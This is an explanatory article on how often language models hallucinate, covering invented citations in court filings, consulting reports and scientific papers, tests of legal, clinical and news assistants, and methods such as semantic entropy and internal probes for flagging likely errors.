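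Few researchers have tried to measure the others. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed risks to patient safety. The hallucination rates it reports range from 1.47% to 61.6%, so a single "medical hallucination rate" would mean little.

*Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* reviewed 11 studies on dementia care and found none that followed a model's use with patients over time. Only two counted hallucinations. One of these found no invented content in answers to 60 questions from carers, but if the questions were independent, the true error rate could still be nearly 5%.

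### Consulting reports and government documents

In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to repay part of the roughly A$440,000 it had charged the Australian government for a report, according to the Associated Press. The report, on a computer system that automates welfare penalties, cited works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a GPT-4o model. The government said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

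A report on AI by KPMG, another of the largest accounting and consulting firms, had similar trouble in 2026. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, describes it as full of AI hallucinations. The article also reports a warning from GPTZero that invented citations are becoming more common. GPTZero has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells software for detecting AI-written text, but other evidence supports the claim, at least for scientific papers. Governments have had the same problem. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collected five cases in which AI-generated text or citations ended up in official or semi-official documents.

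A few examples can't show how common such errors are in consulting. Rudge could check the Deloitte report because the government had published it. Consultants write many reports that only the client sees, and the client may lack the expertise to recognize a false reference. A client who does find one may settle the matter privately.

### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientific references are easier to audit because anyone can compare a large sample with catalogues of published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large repositories. The number of references to works that do not exist rose sharply after language models came into wide use. A conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932 hallucinated references.

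Even if all 111 million references in the audit came from 2025, the invented references from that year would make up 0.13% of them, or about one in 750. The audit also covers earlier years, so the true share for 2025 must be higher. With about 44 references in the average paper, even a rate of 0.13% would mean one invented reference for every 17 papers. The errors are spread over many papers but are more common in fields that took up AI quickly, in text with signs of AI writing, and among small teams and early-career researchers.

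Unedited chatbot output used to contain a far higher share of false references than published papers do. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an older study by Walters and Wilder, who asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references. GPT-3.5 made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 made up 18%. Many of the false references combined real authors' names with invented titles, which makes them harder to spot. The rate in published papers is much lower partly because researchers find many references without a chatbot, and presumably also because some remove the false ones. The audit cannot show how much each of these contributes.

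Yin found that preprint moderators and journals catch only a fraction of the invented references. These references tend to credit men and scholars who are already prominent. Later readers may copy them, and developers may train new models on the papers that contain them. An audit for nonexistent works also cannot detect false descriptions of real ones. In the HalluHard test of research questions, GPT-5.2 with search rarely gave a faulty reference, but the sources it cited did not support about half of its claims. If researchers use such answers without checking them, misdescribed sources may be a bigger problem than invented ones.

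### Why a count of cases is not an error rate

Yin's figures have a denominator, the number of references checked. Charlotin's count does not, because nobody knows how many court filings people have drafted with AI. An error must also pass several steps before it becomes a recorded case. Let F be the number of filings drafted with AI and r the share of drafts that contain a hallucination. Someone corrects a share k of these faulty drafts before filing them. Of the faulty filings that remain, a share d leads to a decision that Charlotin finds. The number of recorded cases is then

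N = F × r × (1 − k) × d.

Here are two imaginary years:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filings drafted with AI (F) | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Drafts with a hallucination (r) | 10% | 4% |
| Faulty drafts corrected before filing (k) | 80% | 80% |
| Faulty filings recorded (d) | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded cases (N) | 200 | 800 |

The model's error rate falls by 60%, but the number of cases quadruples because more people use AI and courts catch more of the errors. The share of faulty drafts that people fail to correct, 1 − k, matters just as much. If people corrected 60% of them instead of 80%, the number of cases would double without any change in the model. Charlotin told OPB that the problem arises because AI is "just too good — but not perfect", and people have less reason to check a tool that is usually right.

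#### More users and longer lists of citations

Several signs suggest that F has grown quickly. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students in summer jobs at firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that over a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, seemed to be drafted with AI, compared with almost none in 2022. *Pro Se Automation* found that people representing themselves filed 16.8% of non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts in fiscal year 2025, compared with about 11% historically. AI may have caused part of that increase, but the share alone does not prove it.

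The error rate r has not fallen steadily. Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had been the free default in ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early models invented or mismatched about 25% of them. That rate was 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These figures exclude misquoted and misrepresented cases, and they may not hold for newer models.

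Newer models in the study also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which are harder to check. A model can therefore become more accurate per citation and still leave readers with more errors to find in its documents, as with longer answers in general.

#### Did the problem peak in early 2026?

Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November, and attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) says the cases "keep growing", but it relies on the running total, which rises even when there are fewer new cases each quarter.

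The decline may be real, but delays in finding cases could explain part of it. The four figures add up to 1,390, so the other 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. In January, Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) put the whole database at only 719 cases, so Charlotin must have added at least 225 older cases since then. If the counts for recent quarters grow in the same way, the gap of 59 cases between the second and third quarters could shrink or disappear. The fourth-quarter figure is also incomplete, because the quarter was little more than half over.

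Even a lasting decline could have several explanations. Models may invent fewer cases, more people may run their drafts through a citation checker, or judges may stop writing about an error that no longer surprises them.

#### The errors that nobody records

Charlotin thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered", and the known cases are few compared with all litigation. *Pro Se Automation* counts 4.6 million non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts since fiscal year 2005, or roughly 210,000 a year. All 1,492 American entries in the October database, from every year and every kind of court, equal about 0.7% of that annual figure. This is reassuring about how often courts record the problem, but it is little evidence of how often AI-assisted filings contain it.

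Some false citations go undetected because neither side has a lawyer, or because the parties settle before anyone checks the citations. Others support a point of law that happens to be correct, so the outcome gives no one a reason to check. According to an article at Social Science Space, undetected cases would probably still be a small share of litigation, but they are more dangerous than detected ones because a court could rely on law that does not exist.

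The lack of a denominator also makes it hard to compare groups. People representing themselves account for 59% of the American entries but file only about 17% of non-prisoner federal civil cases, which suggests they are more likely to file hallucinated material. However, the database also covers state courts, where they may file a much larger share of cases. They may also use AI more often, or judges may examine their filings more closely. For the same reason, Lee warns against using the British percentages to compare error rates between groups.

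Software that detects AI writing could help estimate F, but its results depend heavily on its settings. The Stanford team found that one detector could flag from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints. The team calibrated its own, more conservative estimate using filings from Charlotin's database as known examples of AI writing.

A more direct approach would be to draw filings at random and check every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. This would give the share of all filings with a false citation without anyone having to guess which ones AI had helped to write. Researchers would also need to check filings from before ChatGPT, because people made citation errors then too. Liu and colleagues' checking software found several in old briefs to state supreme courts.

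## How much does it help to let the model look things up?

The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* could have caught the cases ChatGPT invented by searching a case database, so an obvious remedy is for the software to search before it answers. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the long-dominant American legal research companies, began selling tools that do this in 2023. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of the companies' tools in 2024 and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of their responses, although a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

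### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a borrower lies to get a $200,000 mortgage and repays none of it. The bank takes the house when it is worth $150,000 and later sells it for $120,000. A court orders the borrower to repay the bank, minus the value of "any part of the property" the bank has got back. A lawyer wants to know whether the house counts as returned property. The borrower owes $50,000 if it does, and $80,000 if only the money from the sale counts.

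A typical retrieval system handles such a question in five steps:

1. It turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. It fetches passages from an index. Some systems match keywords. Others convert the query and every passage into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and fetch the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's.
3. It ranks the passages and keeps the best few.
4. It places them in the model's prompt, next to the question.
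5. The model writes an answer and cites the passages.

In *Robers v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the phrase refers to the money the banks lost and not to the collateral, so the borrower owes $80,000. In the 2024 tests, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters tool, gave the opposite answer. It stated that a lender who receives the collateral has got back part of the loan, and it cited *Robers* for this rule. The tool had evidently found the right decision, so the error probably arose in the last step. A lawyer who checked only that the case exists would miss the error, because *Robers* is a real Supreme Court decision on this subject.

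Other errors that Magesh and colleagues describe began with the search. One bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters tool, retrieved material on dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases. It needed to search for material on negligence, but the question didn't use that word, and recognizing that negligence was the issue takes some legal knowledge.

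A search by similarity also returns the closest passages even when nothing relevant exists. The researchers asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure decision by a different judge. The search probably matched this decision because it contains the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff's name was William Luther.

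Ranking by similarity doesn't show whether a source is still valid. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI gave a standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a case that no court had overturned, but that case described an older one that the Court had overruled. The excerpt added to the prompt can also leave out the decisive part. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the decision that had struck it down. The decision describes the law before ruling on it, so the model may have received only the description. The researchers couldn't confirm this because they could see which documents the tools had fetched but not which passages the model had received.

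Even a clear passage doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Ask Practical Law AI gave the same outdated abortion standard even though it cited three articles that discuss that standard's reversal, one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

These failures fall into two groups, depending on whether the right passage reached the prompt. If r is the probability that it did, the overall error rate is

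error = r × e₁ + (1 − r) × e₀,

where e₁ is the error rate with the passage and e₀ the rate without it. Suppose r is 90%, e₁ is 5% and e₀ is 40%. The overall rate is then 8.5%, and almost half of the errors come from the 10% of questions for which the search failed. A better reader would not fix those errors, but a model that abstained when its sources didn't answer the question would.

### The Stanford test of legal research tools

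Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick questions that made the tools look bad. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular time or place, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The team pasted each question into each tool by hand. Graders with legal expertise counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. A second grader labeled 48 of the responses again without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels agreed 85.4% of the time.

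The last column below is calculated from the others and leaves out incomplete responses, which are refusals and correct answers without citations.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

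The team also gave the questions to GPT-4 without any documents. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than all three tools, but it also answered more of the questions. Among direct answers, its hallucination rate was about the same as Ask Practical Law AI's. The two Thomson Reuters tools therefore gave fewer false answers than GPT-4 largely because they gave fewer answers. Only Lexis+ AI was clearly more reliable when it answered, with about half GPT-4's rate. Even this difference may slightly overstate the benefit of retrieval, because the prompt told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

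*Commit or Abstain?* suggests a larger benefit by comparing the 17% to 33% range with a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models. The 58% comes from an earlier study that used different questions, so the gap does not measure the effect of retrieval.

The tools also failed for different reasons. The 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* compared the hallucinated responses with the documents each tool had fetched and listed the likely causes. A response could have more than one.

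| Share of hallucinated responses | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor search results | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply (wrong court, place or date) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error in reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw more often misread relevant documents. Westlaw's answers also averaged 350 words to Lexis's 219. If errors were spread evenly through the text, the extra length alone would raise Lexis's 17% error rate to about 26%, accounting for roughly half of the difference between the two tools' rates.

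#### What the publishers objected to

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. The company replied that this tool searches how-to guides and templates and is not meant for researching case law, according to LawSites (2024), a legal technology news site. The objection was fair, although Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to its tool for case law research. It then granted access, and that tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

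LexisNexis said that its own analysis found a much lower rate and that the researchers had defined hallucination broadly. The company's promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations" means that each link leads to a real document. By that standard, neither the *Luther v. Locke* answer nor Westlaw's answer about *Robers* contained a hallucination. Lawyers need more than a working link, so the broader definition is more useful. LexisNexis also pointed out that it had released a new version in late April 2024, after the tests. This is a stronger objection, because the 17% rate comes from a version that customers no longer use.

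The researchers chose difficult questions and don't present their figures as the error rate in everyday legal work. With 202 questions, the 17% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

### Legal tools since 2024

LexisNexis released a newer assistant, Protégé, in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel Legal that August, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*. There are few independent results for these products. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of practicing lawyers with ChatGPT and three smaller legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 questions about American law. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the comparison did not include the market leaders.

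All four AI systems outscored the lawyers, and ChatGPT did well even though it is not a legal product. Vals AI submitted each question once, without follow-ups, in July 2025, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* notes that the systems were weaker on questions that involved several jurisdictions or called for specific citations. The comparison with lawyers is useful because people also make research errors, but the score is not a hallucination rate, since it combined accuracy with the quality of the sources and the suitability of the answer.

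Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested tools from the two large legal publishers on a task poorly suited to retrieval. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether particular states have particular rules on unemployment insurance. A team of lawyers at the US Department of Labor spends more than six months each year compiling the answers. Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%, both slightly below the 66% that an ordinary retrieval system had scored in earlier research.

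The two products erred in opposite directions. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the rules that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the rules, and a smaller share of its "yes" answers, 31%, were wrong. One question was whether a state may recover overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefits. Alabama has such a law and Alaska does not. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" for Alaska and cited unrelated sections of the code. Lexis+ AI left both states off its list, and a reader could not have told from the list that the omission was right for Alaska and wrong for Alabama.

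STARA, a research tool that some members of the team had helped build, got 83% right. It keeps each provision together with its definitions, cross-references and parent sections, and then has a language model judge whether the provision is relevant. Some of its apparent errors were rules that the government lawyers had missed, and correcting for these raised its score to 92%. The team did not make the same correction for the commercial tools, so the fair comparison is between their scores and STARA's 83%. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the team had to cut most of the background.

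Errors from the publishers' tools still reach courts. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* quotes a public defender who described asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity. An answer might describe the courts as split and cite a case for one side, but "the case does not say what the AI assistant said it says".

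### Clinical evidence tools

OpenEvidence, a search assistant for clinicians, relies on a curated collection instead of the open web. The collection began with material from American government agencies and grew through licensing deals with publishers such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to the review *OpenEvidence*. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries used the tool to look up ten common conditions. They rated about 88% of the results as completely or almost entirely accurate, but gave only 73% equally high ratings for comprehensiveness.

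These ratings are encouraging but do not give an error rate. An "almost entirely" accurate answer may still contain a false dose, and the clinicians who rated the answers also wrote the study. The published evidence and the model's memory are probably both strongest for common conditions. Answers fitted local guidelines better when the search came from the United States, so a doctor in Kenya may get a well-sourced answer that recommends a drug the local hospital does not stock.

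### News questions

News is difficult for retrieval because an article that was correct last month may now be wrong. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries test ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). Journalists asked questions such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" and reviewed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them (DW, 2025).

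DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. The 20% figure is the better guide to how often the assistants misinformed people about the news, because the 45% also includes missing context and opinion presented as fact.

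Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming each of the four supplied a quarter of the answers. Because all four had access to the same web, much of the difference must come from how each product selects and credits its sources.

The BBC's own test eight months earlier had found significant problems in more than half of the answers. The EBU and BBC warn that the two sets of results are not directly comparable, so the apparent modest improvement since then is uncertain. They do not appear to have repeated the study in 2026, so the figures describe assistants that are now more than a year old.

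### Faithfulness to a supplied document

Another kind of test gives the model the right document instead of having it search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, FACTS Grounding. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, from a field such as medicine, law or finance, and a request that the model must answer from the document alone. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge each response. A judge rejects a response if it contains even one claim that the document doesn't support, or if it is too vague to be useful. The final score is the average of the two judges' acceptance rates.

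Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in December 2025, with 74.2%, and by March 2026 GPT-5.2 had reached 76.2% (Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*). It is tempting to conclude that the best models still misreport a quarter of the documents they are given, but the judges make too many mistakes for that. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

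| Judge | Grounded responses accepted | Ungrounded responses rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 of 252 | 33 of 68 |
| GPT-5 | 183 of 252 | 46 of 68 |

If the judges made errors at these rates on every model, a model whose responses were all grounded would score only about 78%. The leading models score close to that, so their true rate of ungrounded responses may be well below a quarter. The sample is small, and the judges may do better or worse on newer models. Differences between models are more informative than the absolute scores. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 36.2%, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5.

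The choice of judges also affects comparisons over time. The first leaderboard (Google DeepMind, 2024) used older judges and had a top score of 83.6%. The later drop to 74.2% does not mean that models became less faithful.

### Which questions suit retrieval?

Search helps most when one page states the answer plainly and the answer doesn't change. On SimpleQA, for example, web search raised the accuracy of GPT-5's reasoning version from 55% to 95%, because a model that finds the right page only has to copy a name or a date.

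Questions that combine facts are harder because one search rarely finds everything. For one part of the FACTS leaderboard's search test, Cheng and colleagues replaced a name with a description, so that "the birthplace of John Lennon" became "the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". On such questions, earlier Gemini models scored 30% without search and 38% with it. Newer models search several times and do much better. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches per question and got 83.8% of the whole search test right. Claude Opus 4.5 got 73.2% right but declined to answer 16.9%, so it answered about 10% wrong, compared with about 12% for Gemini 3 Pro.

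Combining sources is much harder when they disagree. Two pages usually give the same birthplace for a person, but two court decisions can state opposite rules, and the right answer depends on which court ranks higher and which decision came later. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore proposes judging each legal claim by whether its source has authority in that place, at that date and at that stage of a case. Checking whether the passage contains similar words would not establish any of this.

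Retrieval is weakest when the correct answer is that something doesn't exist. A single passage can prove that Alabama has a law, but to prove that Alaska lacks one, the system would have to search the whole code and recognize every possible wording. The government lawyers' own list omitted five states with laws on support for unemployed people who start a business, so a tool that looked up that list would have repeated the mistake and cited an official source for it.

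The legal tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, and Lexis+ AI and Westlaw often corrected the user. A search can usually find something that contradicts a mistaken premise about a famous case, but a case database contains nothing to show that Judge Wilgarten is fictional.

### Curated sources, quotations and citation checks

A curated collection keeps out satire, forged papers and abandoned web pages. But a model can still misread good material, as Ask Practical Law AI did with articles that lawyers had written and edited. A narrow collection also leaves more questions unanswered, which helps explain why that tool gave incomplete responses 62% of the time. Many people will go back to a general chatbot if a tool refuses most questions.

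Quoting the source verbatim makes misreadings easier to spot. Software can check whether a quoted sentence appears in the source without using a language model. If Westlaw's tool had quoted the key sentence of *Robers* beside its answer, the lawyer could have seen the contradiction without opening the case. A real quotation can still mislead if it comes from the wrong part of a document. Westlaw's tool reported that the court in a case about the online game *Second Life* had recognized players' rights to their digital creations. The passage it relied on was the court's description of an announcement by the game's owner.

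Software can also confirm that a cited case exists. Lexis+ AI adds a link only when it can match the citation to its own database, so a missing link is a warning. But a filter that removes bad citations can make matters worse if the false claim stays, because the reader then has no source to check. Magesh and colleagues found several Westlaw answers that stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool wrote the claim first and then suppressed the citation because the database had flagged the case as bad law.

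Liu and colleagues tested whether AI can catch the subtler errors as well. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 model-written descriptions of court rulings. The best system, GPT-5 with access to legal search tools, caught 84.4% of the faulty citations. It found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented rulings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers.

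The system also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was 55.0%. Since it caught 84.4% of the errors, this implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test were faulty. A careful lawyer's brief would contain a smaller proportion of faulty citations, so an even smaller share of the warnings would be correct. The system took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt.

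Some of its failures came from gaps in free databases, not from the model. These databases often lack the page numbers of printed court reports, and without them neither software nor a person can confirm that a quotation is on page 514 rather than 511. Commercial databases have the numbers, but people who represent themselves rarely have a subscription, and they file most of the known false citations.

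## Can a system detect its own likely errors and hold back?

Looking things up doesn't help when no page states the answer, and a model can misread the page it finds. A system can still keep an error from reaching the user if it flags the answer as doubtful before showing it. Several methods give each answer a risk score, and if the score is too high, software can withhold the answer, search again or ask a person.

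Researchers usually compare these scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation of wrong answers from right ones would give 1.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The method that takes the least computation is to have the model state the probability that its answer is correct, which adds only a few tokens and works with any chatbot. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 four-option questions. Some questions were calculations or puzzles about moving objects. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could not know, such as the color of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

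The team used the Brier score, the average of (q − c)², where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that guessed at random, with a 25% chance of being right, and always reported 25% confidence would score 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

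The Brier score depends on a model's accuracy as well as on how well it judges its own answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right, so it could have scored about 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score was better, so its confidence carried some information about individual questions. However, the test mixed calculations that most models get right with questions that nobody could answer from memory, and a model could improve its score a lot just by telling the two kinds apart. It is harder for a model to tell a birthday it has learned from one it has made up.

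Other evidence is less favorable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that one research programme tested seven frontier models and that stated confidence failed a validity test in all of them. It also reports that token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence did. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward for calibration, which made its stated confidence better calibrated, but the model was still poor at ranking its own answers.

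### Sampling several answers

A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, although the prompt was the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this kind of disagreement into a risk score:

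1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. The team used ten samples.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France. A language model makes this judgment.
3. Calculate the semantic entropy, SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C), where the sum runs over the groups and P(C) is the probability that the model gives to the meaning of group C.

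If the developer does not reveal token probabilities, P(C) can be the share of the samples in group C. Suppose six of ten answers to the sotorasib question are G12C, three are G12D and one names another protein. The entropy is then −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90.

| Ten sampled answers, by meaning | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- |
| All the same | 0 |
| Nine and one | 0.33 |
| Six, three and one | 0.90 |
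| All different | 2.30 |

Grouping answers by meaning prevents false alarms over wording, since ten differently phrased statements that the capital is Paris have an entropy of zero. But the grouping can go wrong. Llama 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put these answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

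Across five sets of questions and six open models of the time, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy based on exact wording scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70.

Generating ten samples takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one answer, and comparing them takes more. Software compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, in both directions, which takes 18 checks if all ten answers agree and 90 if none do. For a long answer, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. With 20 claims and two questions per claim, that would require 120 extra answers. Some versions need less computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate, and *Semantic Entropy Probes*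 (2024) predicts the entropy from the model's internal state without repeated sampling.

The original method did much worse on a newer model. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested it on seven sets of questions, and its AUROC for GPT-5.4 was between 0.48 and 0.62. A score based on how much the model's token probabilities varied between samples did better on all seven sets, at 0.56 to 0.81, though no method was best in every case.

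Part of the drop may be due to how the team grouped the answers. It grouped answers with similar embeddings instead of testing whether they implied each other, and two summaries that differ in one figure can have almost identical embeddings. A variant that skips the grouping and uses the degree of similarity scored 0.75 on financial summaries and 0.77 on handwritten cheques, compared with 0.49 and 0.50 for the standard version. But the variant scored only 0.54 on finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience, so the grouping does not explain the whole drop.

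### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal state while the model writes. Unlike the signals for familiar names that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma, it learns from labelled errors. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers as supported or unsupported. They then trained a probe to calculate, for each token i,

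pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b),

where hᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the token in a late layer of the model, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result into a probability. The risk score for a name or date is the highest pᵢ of any of its tokens. A stronger version of the probe also makes small adjustments to the model itself.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each cell shows the AUROC, then the share of false details the method catches when it wrongly flags 10% of the true ones.

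| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Stronger probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |

The probe's results on HealthBench are encouraging because its training included no prompts from that benchmark. It adds almost no computation, since it reads numbers the model already produces. However, only the developer, or someone running an open-weight model, can see those numbers.

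A probe for invented details can miss false statements about real ones. Westlaw's tool, for example, misreported the rule in *Robers*, which is a real case, so there was no invented name to detect. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limit and consider their probes too unreliable for high-stakes use. In their test, stopping Llama from answering SimpleQA questions that the probe flagged reduced hallucinations meaningfully but also removed about half of the correct answers. Probes are also better suited to withholding errors than to correcting them. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a null result from steering, which alters the model's internal activity to change what it writes.

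### Falsehoods that a model repeats every time

Sampling can't detect an error that appears in every sample. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in a news release from the University of Oxford (2024). Such an error has a semantic entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, so it scores at least as well as any correct answer.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. They tested each method separately on these errors and on errors whose meaning varied across samples, using four open models and two sets of questions.

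| AUROC (range over models and question sets) | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on similar questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Probes lost the least, but they also did worse when the training questions came from a different field. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If newer models follow this pattern, the remaining errors will increasingly be the ones hardest to detect. This may be another reason semantic entropy did so badly on GPT-5.4.

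Estimates of how common these errors are depend heavily on the definition:

- Llama 3 8B gave identical text in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on one set of questions, according to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026).
- *HACK* (2025) looked only at hallucinations about facts that the model knew. Between 9% and 43% of them came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.
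- Pawar and colleagues found that all the samples fell into one group for 39% of hallucinated answers on a set of ambiguous questions and for 99% on financial summaries. The second figure is probably inflated by the way they grouped answers.

Taking more samples also helps detect more errors. A model that gives a particular wrong answer 90% of the time will give it in all 10 samples 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), but in all 15 only 21% of the time. More samples don't help detect an error that the model makes every time.

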